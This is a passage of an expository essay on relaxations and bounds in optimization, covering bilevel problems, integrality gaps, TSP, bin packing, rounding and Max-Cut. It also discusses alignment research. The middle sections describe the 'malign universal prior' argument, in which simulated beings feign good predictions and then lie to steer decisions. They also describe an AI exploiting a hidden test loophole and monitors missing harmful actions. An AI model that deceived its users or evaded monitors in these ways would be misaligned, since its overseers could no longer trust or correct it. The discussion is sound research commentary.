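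Ignoring slack constraints, another habit from ordinary optimization, also fails here. In another of Beck and colleagues' examples, the leader minimizes x but needs y to be at least 1 + x/2. The follower minimizes y but must keep it at or above both 2x − 2 and 1/2. The leader's best choice is x = 2, and the follower replies with y = 2, well above its floor of 1/2. In an ordinary problem, raising that floor to 1 would change nothing, because the optimum already satisfies it. Here it makes the follower reply to x = 0 with y = 1, which meets the leader's requirement, so the optimum falls from 2 to 0. Wentworth's advice to set slack constraints aside is therefore riskier when the constraints belong to the follower.

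The other habit is to treat an infeasible relaxation as proof that the original problem is infeasible. Suppose the leader picks x between 0 and 2 to maximize x + y, and the follower then picks y, which must be at least x, to maximize y. If y can be at most 5, the leader picks 2, the follower picks 5, and the leader scores 7. If we remove the cap, the follower has no best reply, because a larger y is always better. By Beck and colleagues' definition, the leader's problem then has no feasible solution, even though the capped problem had one.

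### Assuming that the follower cooperates

An analyst can get a valid bound from a two-level problem by dropping the follower's objective and letting the leader choose y as well, as if the follower would do whatever the leader wanted. This is a true relaxation because every original solution is still available and scores the same, but the resulting plan can be bad.

Ashraf, Lamperski and Prokopyev, in *Generalizing single-level relaxations for bilevel linear programs*, give an example that we can read as a defender protecting three items from a thief. The defender has a budget of 2, and blocking items 1, 2 and 3 costs 1, 2 and 1 respectively. The thief then takes up to two unblocked items. The three items are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the thief, and 1, 2 and 2 to the defender.

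| Items blocked | Items taken | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |

The true optimum is a loss of 2. A cooperative thief would take nothing, so the relaxation gives a loss of 0. That is a valid lower bound, but it is the same for every row of the table, so it gives the defender no reason to block anything. If the defender blocks nothing, the real thief takes items 2 and 3, and the loss is 4. This is a valid upper bound because blocking nothing is a real plan. So the analyst knows that the optimum is between 0 and 4.

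The loss can also be arbitrarily large, even when the bound is exact. In a variant, the defender can block one item and the thief can take one. The defender loses M, which can be any number above 1, if the thief takes item 3, and loses 1 if the thief takes either of the others. The thief still likes item 3 best, so the defender should block it, for a loss of 1. Suppose the defender assumes only that the thief will leave item 3 alone and will otherwise act selfishly. The relaxed problem then has an optimal loss of 1, which is exactly right. But blocking item 2 looks just as good as blocking item 3, and if the defender blocks item 2, the thief takes item 3 and the loss is M.

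If the defender instead assumes cooperation only about item 1, the relaxation gives a loss of 1 and the correct plan. Ashraf and colleagues use this kind of partial cooperation to build a series of bounds. As the analyst returns more choices to the follower, the bound never gets worse, though the problem gets harder to solve. In the first example the bounds are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The plans don't always improve along with the bounds, and their real losses can be 4, 2, 3 and 2, depending on how the analyst breaks ties.

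An analyst could also assume that the thief wants only to hurt the defender. This gives an upper bound on the optimum, because the thief's real choice can't be worse for the defender than the worst one available. In both examples this pessimistic bound happens to equal the optimum and leads to the right plan.

In alignment, the cooperative assumption is that the AI will do whatever is best for its developers. We can use it to show that even a cooperative AI could not achieve a goal. But it gives little help in choosing among safeguards, because the choice hardly matters if the AI is cooperative.

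### What Wentworth's argument assumes

To defend his 2020 advice on finding the hard parts of alignment, Wentworth claimed that a relaxed alignment problem can never be harder than the original. He wrote that computing power and data are both growing quickly, so researchers should treat any problem that more of both would solve as easy. We basically know how to make the best possible predictions with unlimited computing power and data, so he also treated predictive power as easy to get. He then suggested asking what would still go wrong if the part of an AI system that models the world used a method such as Solomonoff induction.

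*Solomonoff induction* is an idealized way of predicting the next item in any sequence of data. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This weighting is called the *universal prior*, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

John Maxwell objected in a comment that some failures don't occur with existing algorithms but might appear with much more data and computing power. His example was the "malign universal prior." If he's right, a failure that appears under Wentworth's assumption might not be part of the real problem at all, let alone one of its hard parts.

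### The malign universal prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the argument in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gave a fuller account. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, while another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person. The second takes vastly longer to run, but the prior depends only on a program's length, and the beginning of a universe may be much simpler to describe than a room with a person in it.

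Some of the short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these. These beings may work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and that the output of their own universe affects the prior. They would then have a reason to simulate those people and predict their data correctly, so that their program keeps its weight. When the people faced a decision the beings cared about, the beings would output whatever prediction served their own goals.

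Xu argues that such a program needs only the laws and starting state of a universe, because the beings in it come up with the plan to lie themselves. The program therefore doesn't need a separate instruction to start lying, which might seem to make it longer than an honest one. He roughly guesses that specifying a universe that produces such beings would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, and that describing the circumstances of someone using the prior to make an important decision would take at least a million, so the extra universe seems to add little length by comparison.

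The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the beings don't have enough computing power to work out how to use their influence over the universal prior. They live inside ordinary programs, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that substitute, because it would favor fast programs and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow.

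A commenter replied that a rough understanding may be enough. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without building a copy of the government. The commenter agreed that the beings must predict more efficiently than the method that contains them, and that a method that wastes no computation would be safe from them, but the methods people build usually waste some.

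In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world, so it may give too much weight to strange explanations of its own situation. But the argument requires a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves fairly early, has a lot of computing power and cares about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

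Maxwell thought the key issue was whether such a failure would affect any algorithm at a large enough scale or was specific to this one. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it. If that is right, the worry is not specific to this algorithm, but it may not apply even to the universal prior if nostalgebraist is right.

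### Allowed, but not required

Wentworth replied to Maxwell that his conclusion doesn't depend on how that debate turns out. A problem isn't hard just because one algorithm fails when computing power is unlimited. Removing the limit lets designers use Solomonoff induction but doesn't require them to. If they can avoid the failure simply by using something else, the problem is easy with unlimited computing power, just as it is with limited computing power.

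This is correct as an argument about the designer's options. Every design that works on ordinary hardware is still available and works as before. The universal prior is then like design R with a very large r, a new option the designer can decline.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposes a predictor of this kind that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total prediction error is still bounded relative to that of any efficient program in that set. Another reader answers that this bound doesn't rule out a program that predicts well for years and then gives one false answer when it matters. If that is right, switching to the smaller predictor doesn't remove the failure. The failure would then also occur with limited computing power, so it wouldn't count against Wentworth's inequality.

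Maxwell's objection is stronger against the claim that predictive power is easy to obtain. If the best predictor we can define might serve someone else's goals, then reducing a problem to prediction doesn't solve it, even with unlimited computing power, because the designer still has to find a predictor that is both good and trustworthy.

Wentworth's reply fails if the AI gets the extra computing power regardless of what the developer does. Suppose a developer tests a system with a puzzle that has a hidden loophole, and the test works only because the system can't search long enough to find it. If every computer becomes unlimited, the system finds the loophole and the test fails. The developer has made the same choice but the system's response has changed, as happened to the leader who chose x = 2 and saw 22 become 13. A solution to the original problem no longer solves the new one, so the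 new problem can be harder. By Wentworth's own check, someone has made a mistake, which here was calling the new problem a relaxation.

"Could we solve this if we had unlimited computing power?" is easy to confuse with "What would go wrong if the AI had unlimited computing power?" In the first question, the designer has more options, so a failure to find any solution is some evidence that the real problem is hard. Wentworth's comment defends an argument of this kind. The advice in his post is closer to the second question, which is about a change to the follower, the AI. Even if nobody can find a safe design for an AI with unlimited computing power, one may still exist for a weaker AI.

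The second question can still provide a bound, though in the other direction. If a design is safe whatever an unlimited AI does, it is also safe with a limited AI, because the limited AI can take only a subset of the same actions. The bound holds only if the developer treats the AI as an adversary and considers everything it could do. It isn't enough to show that an unlimited AI with particular goals would choose to behave well, because a weaker AI with the same goals might cause an accident that the stronger one would have foreseen.

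A developer can turn the second question back into the first by making the AI's limit part of the design. A cap on running time, for example, applies however much computing power the developer has. But if the AI can get computing power elsewhere, the developer doesn't control its limit. The developer may also give away computing power unintentionally. Running every program in the universal prior would mean running any beings those programs contain, and the debate about malignity is largely about how much those beings could do with the computing power they received. In proposals for debate between AIs, where two systems argue in front of a judge, extra computing power goes to both the honest and the dishonest debater, so both sides of the problem change at once.

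## Measuring the gap between the relaxed and the real answer

A valid bound can still be far from the optimum. The LP relaxation of the four-project problem gives 18 and the optimum is 16, but an analyst who knew only that 18 was an upper bound could not rule out an optimum of 3. Operations researchers measure this gap either for the instance they are solving or across every instance to which the relaxation might be applied.

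For a single instance, the *optimality gap* is the difference between the bound and the *incumbent*, the best feasible value found so far. If the bound is 18 and the analyst has found only B with D, worth 14, the gap is 4. Finding A alone, worth 16, reduces the gap to 2. Penalizing violations of the exclusions then lowers the bound to 16, which reduces it to zero. A gap can therefore come from a weak bound, a weak incumbent or both, and the analyst can't tell which from the number alone.

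The *integrality gap* of a relaxation is the worst ratio, over all instances of a problem, between the true optimum and the relaxed optimum. Mathematicians prove bounds on it that hold even for instances nobody has seen yet, but the ratio for most instances may be much better than the worst one.

### One fractional point, two questions

A complete graph with 10 vertices has an edge between every two of them, which makes 45 edges. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that touches every edge. A cover of this graph can omit one vertex but not two, because it would then miss the edge between them, so the smallest cover has 9 vertices. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Every two vertices in this graph share an edge, so the largest independent set has 1 vertex.

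We can write either problem as a program by giving each vertex a variable that is 1 if the vertex is in the set and 0 if not. The two variables on each edge must add up to at least 1 for a cover and at most 1 for an independent set. If we allow fractions, setting all ten variables to 1/2 satisfies both versions and gives a total of 5. No fractional solution does better. Adding up the 45 edge constraints counts each variable nine times, so the total must be at least 5 for a cover and at most 5 for an independent set.

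The relaxed answer to both questions is thus the same point with the same value, 5, while the true answers are 9 and 1.

For covers, that 5 is informative. On any graph, rounding every variable of 1/2 or more up to 1 gives a real cover at no more than twice the LP value, so the optimum lies between 5 and 10. On complete graphs, the ratio of the optimum to the LP value is 9/5 with 10 vertices and approaches 2 as the graph grows, so the integrality gap is exactly 2. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased model, contains a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor below 2 unless P = NP, meaning unless fast algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none.

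For independent sets, the LP bound is nearly worthless. Setting every variable to 1/2 is allowed on every graph, so the bound is never below half the number of vertices. On a complete graph with 1,000 vertices, the LP gives 500, while the largest independent set has one vertex. The ratio between the two grows without limit as the complete graph gets larger. If an analyst gets a bound of 500 on some other graph with 1,000 vertices, the optimum could be anywhere from 1 to 500.

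Yet the two problems are equivalent. The vertices outside a cover always form an independent set, so on ten vertices, subtracting an answer to one problem from 10 gives an answer to the other. The relaxation is off by 4 vertices in both cases. The ratio is small when we count the vertices in the cover and large when we count those left out, so a percentage gap depends on what the analyst chose to count.

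### The traveling salesman

The traveling-salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In the metric version, a direct trip is never longer than a detour. The *subtour relaxation* gives each pair of cities a variable between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tour travels directly between them and 0 means it doesn't. The variables at each city must add up to 2, for one trip in and one trip out. For any group of cities that leaves some out, the variables that cross its boundary must add up to at least 2, which prevents the tour from splitting into separate loops. The relaxation drops only the requirement that the variables be whole numbers.

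Two triangles of cities show how that can fail. A road of k steps joins each corner of one triangle to the matching corner of the other, with a city at the end of each step, making 3k + 3 cities in all. Every step and every triangle side has length 1, and the distance between two cities is the length of the shortest route between them. The relaxation uses all three roads once and half of each triangle side, for a total length of 3k + 3.

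A real tour must return to its start, so it crosses between the triangles an even number of times and cannot use each of the three roads exactly once. The best tour goes out along one road and returns along another. It covers the third by going in from each end and turning back, which leaves one step unused. Its length is 4k + 2. With k = 10, the relaxation gives 33 and the shortest tour is 42, a ratio of 1.27. As k grows, the ratio approaches 4/3.

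Nobody has found a ratio above 4/3, and a conjecture from before 1990 is that none exists. The proven limit is much weaker. In 1980 Laurence Wolsey showed that the ratio is never above 3/2, using a method that joins all the cities with the shortest possible network, then pairs up the cities that have an odd number of links and connects each pair. *On the Integrality Gap of the Subtour LP for the 1,2-TSP* (2011) explains that the network's length is at most the LP value and the added links' total length is at most half of it. About forty years later, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the 3/2 limit by slightly more than 10⁻³⁶. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (September 2026) increased that improvement to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

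Progress has been greater when distances count steps in a network, as in the example. In November 2026, *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the limit for these instances from 7/5 to 89/64, or about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years. From the relaxed answer of 33 alone, an analyst can now conclude that the shortest tour is at most 45. The general limit of just under 3/2 gives 49, and the conjecture, which is still open even for these instances, would give 44.

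For a fixed number of cities, a computer can settle the conjecture by checking every case. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. There are finitely many corners, and for each one the computer can find the distances that make the ratio worst. Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, confirmed the earlier results for up to 10 cities. They also found that the published lists omitted one corner for 11 cities and 22 for 12, so the earlier checks at those sizes were incomplete. They extended the list to 14 cities, and their results still support the conjecture.

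Brute force won't get much further, because the number of essentially different corners grows too quickly with the number of cities. *Vertices of the Subtour Polytope* (2026), a dataset that now reaches 15 cities, gives 462 corners for 10 cities, 4,973 for 11 and 68,342 for 12.

In *The Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem is 4/3 if...*, Villa, Vercesi and colleagues (2026) prove the conjecture for any number of cities, n, as long as the relaxed solution has at most n + 8 non-zero variables. The two-triangle example has n + 3, the fewest a fractional corner can have. They suspect that the worst case always has this few, and proving that would settle the whole conjecture.

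### What is unbounded in bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of finding the fewest bins of size 1 that will hold a list of items. Its strongest standard relaxation, the *configuration LP*, has one variable for every set of items that fits in a bin. The variables can be fractions, as long as those for the sets containing each item add up to at least 1. With three items of size 1/2, the LP solution uses half a bin for each of the three possible pairs. Each item is in two pairs, so it is fully packed, and the total is 1.5 bins. A real packing needs 2.

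The number of bins is a whole number, so the analyst can round 1.5 up to 2, which is exact in this case. A long-standing conjecture was that the rounded value is never more than one bin too low. OpenAI refuted it in a paper dated September 24, 2026, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* under "unbounded configuration-LP gaps." The gap between the optimum and the LP value is unbounded in the sense that, for any number c, some list of items needs more than c bins beyond the LP value.

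In *A Logarithmic Additive Integrality Gap for Bin Packing*, Hoberg and Rothvoss (2015) proved that the difference between the relaxed and real answers grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bins. The difference as a share of the number of bins therefore shrinks toward zero as that number grows.

*Additive Ω(log\* OPT) Gap for Bin Packing with Three Items per Bin* (Doron-Arad, November 2026) shows that on some lists, even if every item is close to 1/3 in size, the difference between the relaxed and real answers must grow at least in proportion to log\* of the number of bins. Log\* is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm before the result is 1 or less. It is 4 for 65,536 bins and 5 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bins, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The true rate lies between log\* and the ordinary logarithm.

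The construction starts from the complete graph on four vertices. Its smallest vertex cover has 3 vertices, but the LP that sets every variable to 1/2 gives 2. A branching tree magnifies this shortfall of one vertex into a shortfall of many bins. The tree starts with a single leaf and has 2, 10 and then 699,050 leaves after its first three rounds of growth. With Doron-Arad's parameters, it grows for more than 10²⁸ rounds. A list of items this large will never come up in truck packing, so the theorem gives no reason to distrust the configuration LP in practice.

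### Narrowing the gap

An analyst can improve a weak bound by adding a *cutting plane*, a constraint that every real solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. In the independent-set problem on ten vertices, take any three vertices with variables x, y and z. Their edge constraints add up to 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, so x + y + z is at most 1.5. In a real solution the sum is a whole number, so it is at most 1. Setting all three to 1/2 violates this, and adding the constraint for every three vertices lowers the bound from 5 to 10/3. The same argument works for larger groups:

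| Size of the groups that may contain at most one chosen vertex | Bound on the independent set | Matching bound on the cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the edges) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

The last row needs only one constraint, and it closes both gaps.

*Comb inequalities* are one useful family of cuts for the traveling salesman problem. In the two-triangle example, a large boundary surrounds one triangle, and three small boundaries each surround one of its corners and the next city along the road. A tour crosses every boundary an even number of times, and at least twice. If it crosses each small boundary only twice, it travels directly between the two cities inside each one, and these three trips all cross the large boundary. It must then cross the large boundary at least four times, for a total of at least 10 crossings. If it crosses any small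 boundary more than twice, it does so at least four times, and the total is again at least 10. The relaxed solution has only 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, so the comb inequality, which requires at least 10, excludes it.

Finding the right cut can be as hard as the original problem. *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* (Finet and Drouin-Touchette, October 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a violated comb inequality when one exists. This holds even if every variable is 0, 1/2 or 1, as in the example. Solvers instead use rules of thumb, which can miss a cut and leave the bound weaker but still valid. These rules are well worth using, because the exact solver Concorde took more than twice as long on 15 problems with 1,000 to 2,500 cities when its developers switched off two of its comb routines.

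When cuts no longer help enough, the solver uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, as the analyst did by accepting or rejecting project A. The solver closes a case if the relaxation is infeasible, if the bound is no better than the incumbent (the best feasible solution found so far), or if the relaxed solution is feasible in the original problem and has the same value there. That solution becomes the new incumbent if it is better than the current one.

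Suppose a solver looks for the largest independent set in a complete graph of ten vertices, using only the edge constraints. If the first vertex is in the set, all the others must be out, so the relaxed solution is a whole-number solution of size 1 and this case needs no further search. If the first vertex is out, nine vertices remain and the bound is 4.5. Splitting on the second vertex lowers the bound to 4, and each further split lowers it by another 0.5. After seven splits, three vertices remain and the bound is 1.5. No whole number up to 1.5 is larger than 1, so the search ends. With 1,000 vertices, the solver would need 997 splits to prove what it could prove with a single cut, which is why modern solvers combine splitting with cuts.

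A solver can also stop early and report the gap. Suppose it has found the tour of length 42 in the example with 33 cities. The initial bound of 33 shows that this tour is at most 27.3% longer than the shortest. If cuts and splits raise the bound to 40, the figure drops to 5%. Once the bound passes 41, the tour must be optimal, because all tour lengths are whole numbers. These percentages are correct for this instance even without a proof of the 4/3 conjecture. But instances near the worst case take longer to solve. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) describes sets of points in the plane whose ratio approaches 4/3 and links that gap to long running times.

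Often the incumbent is already optimal and only a good enough bound is missing. In December 2019, the commercial solver Gurobi took about 11 hours to find a solution of value 208 to a packing problem in MIPLIB, a standard library of test problems. The problem stayed open because nobody had proved that 208 was optimal. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proved it in 20 minutes in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026). Other programs only improve the incumbent. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open problems on which its local search found better solutions than anyone had before, but finding a better solution doesn't prove that it is optimal.

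### What an alignment argument would need

To report a gap, an alignment researcher would need to score the relaxed and real problems on the same scale. They would also need a proven bound from the relaxed problem and a real system that meets every constraint and can serve as the incumbent.

Alignment researchers usually have no scale for measuring this gap. Most of the relaxed problems they discuss have only two outcomes, pass or fail, such as whether an agent can trust its successor or whether a program would fill the universe with diamond. This leaves no numerical values to subtract. If a design works with unlimited computing power, nobody can calculate whether a version with limited computing power would be 5% worse or useless.

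Experimenters do supply a scale when they choose a test score or a failure rate, and what they count then matters as much as it did for covers and independent sets. Suppose someone proves that no monitor can catch more than 99.9% of an AI system's harmful actions, and the best existing monitor catches 99%. If we count the actions it catches, the existing monitor is within 1% of the bound. If we count the actions it misses, it misses ten times the minimum set by the bound. The second figure is the relevant one when a single missed action could be a disaster.

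Even with a scale, proven bounds are rare. Some experimenters compare a system with one trained under better conditions. For example, *performance gap recovered* is how far weak supervision moves a strong model from the weak supervisor's performance toward the strong model's ceiling, as a share of the distance between them. But that ceiling is measured rather than proven, so a better training method might exceed it. A bound of zero failures is always valid, but it is the same for every design, like the loss of 0 that the defender got by assuming the thief would cooperate.

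An existing AI system can serve as an incumbent only if it is feasible. Anyone can check a packing by adding up the sizes in each bin, but no comparable check exists for "behaves as intended." A system that passes every test may still misbehave in a situation nobody tested, and a gap calculated from its score could then be far too small. An analyst who mistook A with D for an affordable plan would soon notice, because its value of 20 is above the bound of 18. An alignment researcher who mistook an infeasible system for a feasible one would get no such warning without a proven bound.

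## Turning a relaxed solution into a feasible one

A bound can show that a plan is good, but it doesn't provide one. *Rounding* is any procedure that turns a relaxed solution into a feasible one. In the four-project problem, the relaxed solution half-funds project D. Rounding up to fund D fully exceeds the budget, while rounding down to drop it gives the optimum.

Rounding down always stays within a budget, but it can lose almost all of the value. Suppose the budget is 100, a small project costs 1 and is worth 2, and a large project costs 100 and is worth 100. The LP relaxation funds the small project, which has more value per unit of cost, and 99% of the large one, for a total value of 101. Rounding down leaves only the small project, worth 2, while the optimum is to fund the large one, worth 100.

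A slightly different rule provably achieves at least half the optimal value when the budget is the only constraint and every project is affordable by itself. In that case, the LP solution funds projects in order of value per unit of cost until the money runs out, so at most one project is partly funded. The analyst compares two plans, keeping all the fully funded projects or funding only the partly funded one in full, and chooses the better. Their values add up to at least the LP value, so the better plan is worth at least half the LP value. Since the LP value is at least the optimum, that plan is also worth at least half the optimum. In the example, the analyst funds the large project.

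This proof compares the plan with the LP value, which the analyst can calculate, so it doesn't require knowing the optimum. Rounding procedures for much harder problems use the same comparison.

### A threshold for vertex cover

The factor-of-2 guarantee for vertex cover comes from rounding every variable of 1/2 or more up to 1 and the rest down to 0. David (2005) gives the proof in *Approximation Algorithms using Tools from LP*.

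The rounded solution is a cover because the two variables on each edge add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more and is rounded up. Rounding at most doubles each variable, so the cover's total weight is at most twice the LP value, which is at most the optimum. The proof also works if the vertices have different weights.

The total loss has two parts. The optimum may be larger than the LP value, and the rounded cover may be larger than the optimum. David points out that the first ratio depends on the integrality gap and the second on the rounding. Either can account for the whole factor of 2, or nearly all of it:

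| Graph, with every variable at 1/2 | LP value | Optimum | Rounded cover | Optimum ÷ LP value | Rounded cover ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, 10 vertices | 5 | 9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| Square, 4 vertices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In both graphs, the analyst can then reach the optimum by removing unnecessary vertices from the cover. But the hardness result for factors below 2 means no fast clean-up can work this well on every graph.

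### Coin flips for set cover

Suppose a health service wants to open as few clinics as possible while serving three villages. Each of the three possible sites serves a different pair of villages. The LP relaxation opens half a clinic at each site, for a total of 1.5, while the integer optimum is 2. This is a small case of *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one of them.

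Threshold rounding still works if no village has many possible sites. If each village has at most f, at least one of its sites has a variable of 1/f or more. Rounding up all such variables therefore serves every village at no more than f times the LP value, which is a poor guarantee if some village has 500 possible sites.

*Randomized rounding* opens each site with a probability equal to its fractional value. With three villages, one pass through the sites has only a 50% chance of serving everyone. If the analyst makes two passes and opens every site chosen in either, the chance rises to 27/32, or about 84%.

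David gives the general proof. The variables of the sites that serve a given village add up to at least 1. The chance that a pass opens none of these sites is the product of (1 − x) over those sites. Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, that product is at most 1/e, or about 37%. One pass could therefore leave more than a third of the villages without a clinic, so the method needs several passes.

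For n villages, David makes about ln n + 2 passes, where ln is the natural logarithm, so 1,000 villages take nine passes. The probability that a given village then has no clinic is at most e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100, so the chance that any of the 1,000 is left out is at most about 12%. The expected number of clinics is at most nine times the LP value. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of needing more than 36 times the LP value is at most one in four.

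For any n, at least half of all runs therefore give a complete cover whose value is at most 4(ln n + 2) times the LP value. The analyst can easily check whether a run has succeeded and try again if not. The chance that ten runs in a row all fail is less than one in a thousand. Unless P = NP, no fast method can improve on the logarithmic factor by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

An analyst can sometimes round a solution without randomness. In Max-SAT, the goal is to set true-or-false variables so that as many conditions as possible hold, where each condition is a list of alternatives such as "x is true or y is false." David shows that setting each variable to true with probability equal to its value in the LP solution achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the LP's objective value. The analyst can instead fix the variables one at a time, always choosing the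 value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied conditions. This expected number never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least as many conditions as the random one does on average.

### A random hyperplane for Max-Cut

*Max-Cut* is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Every division is feasible, so the only concern is how much of the objective value rounding loses. Flipping a coin for each vertex cuts half the edges on average. In 1976, Sahni and Gonzales gave a method that guarantees half the optimum, and nobody improved on that constant for almost twenty years. Proofs from that period compared the cut with the total number of edges. In a large complete graph, even the best cut contains barely more than half the edges, so this comparison cannot give a much better guarantee.

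In *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), Goemans and Williamson compared the cut with a better bound, which they obtained from a *convex relaxation*. A convex relaxation replaces the feasible set with a larger convex set over which optimization is tractable. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

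Each vertex i gets a number yᵢ, equal to 1 in one group and −1 in the other. An edge between i and j contributes (1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 if not. Goemans and Williamson replace each number with an arrow vᵢ of length 1, in as many dimensions as there are vertices. An edge then contributes (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its two ends. This is a relaxation because every original division is still available and scores the same as before, with the arrows of one group pointing one way and those of the other group pointing the opposite way.

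The relaxed problem is convex when written in terms of the matrix Y, which lists the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows. The possible matrices are exactly the symmetric ones that have 1s on the diagonal and are *positive semidefinite*, meaning that xᵀYx ≥ 0 for every vector x. The average of two such matrices is another, and the objective is linear in their entries. Optimizing a linear objective over such matrices is a *semidefinite program*, and computers can solve this one to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

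To round the solution, the analyst picks a random hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and splits the vertices into two groups according to which side their arrows lie on. The hyperplane cuts the plane containing any two given arrows along a random line through the origin, so it separates them with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians.

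| Angle θ | Chance of cutting the edge | Edge's relaxed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio is 2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)). Setting its derivative to zero gives cos θ + θ sin θ = 1, whose solution is θ ≈ 2.3311 radians, or about 133.6°. The ratio reaches its minimum there, just over 0.87856. Each edge is therefore cut with probability at least 0.878 times its relaxed value. Summing over the edges shows that the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum, and so at least 0.878 times the true optimum.

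The *five-cycle*, a ring of five vertices and five edges, is a good test. In the relaxed solution, the arrows lie in a plane, each turned 144° from the one before. Each edge has a relaxed value of 0.9045, for a total of (25 + 5√5)/8, or about 4.52. The random line cuts each edge with probability 0.8, so the expected cut is 5 × 0.8 = 4. A trip around the ring must change groups an even number of times, so no cut can contain all five edges, and the optimum is also 4. Since the average equals the maximum, the rounding always finds an optimal cut.

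The five-cycle has a ratio of 4/4.52, or 0.884, entirely because the bound is too high. On the Petersen graph, a standard example with 10 vertices and 15 edges, most of the loss comes from the rounding:

| Graph | Relaxed value | Optimum | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Five-cycle | 4.52 | 4 | 4 |
| Petersen graph | 12.5 | 12 | 10.98 |

An analyst can reduce the rounding loss by trying many hyperplanes and keeping the best cut. Goemans and Williamson tried 50 on each of their test problems. On three types of random graph with up to 200 vertices, the best cut averaged between 92% and 97% of the relaxed value, well above the guarantee.

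The guarantee is also better when the relaxed value is close to the total number of edges. If it is 99% of the total, most neighboring vertices have arrows that point in nearly opposite directions, and a random hyperplane produces a cut with at least 94.5% of the relaxed value on average.

### Why 0.878 is the limit

A better rounding method could not improve the constant if its cuts are compared only with the value of this relaxation. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, construct graphs whose relaxed value is close to 84% of the edges, while the best cut contains only about 74%. The ratio of the best cut to the relaxed value approaches the Goemans–Williamson constant even when the relaxation includes the triangle inequalities, a standard family of extra constraints.

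A different method might still have done better. In 2007, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that 0.878 is the limit if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Until recently, the best result that didn't rely on the conjecture was that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the optimum (about 0.941) is NP-hard, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026).

A unique game is a set of variables with constraints on pairs of them, where choosing a value for either variable in a pair determines the other. An example is "x − y leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7." If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a tiny share of the constraints must fail. For example, for some fixed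 number of possible values per variable, it would be NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from those in which at most 1% can.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI published the proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also contains a direct proof for Max-Cut that doesn't use the conjecture. Guaranteeing any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant on all graphs is therefore NP-hard.

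The conjecture matters beyond Max-Cut. Prasad Raghavendra had proved in 2008 that, if it holds, a standard semidefinite relaxation followed by a suitable rounding gives the best possible guarantee for every *constraint satisfaction problem*, a problem of satisfying as many small constraints as possible. Relaxing and rounding is now provably the best fast method for all of these problems in the worst case, unless P = NP.

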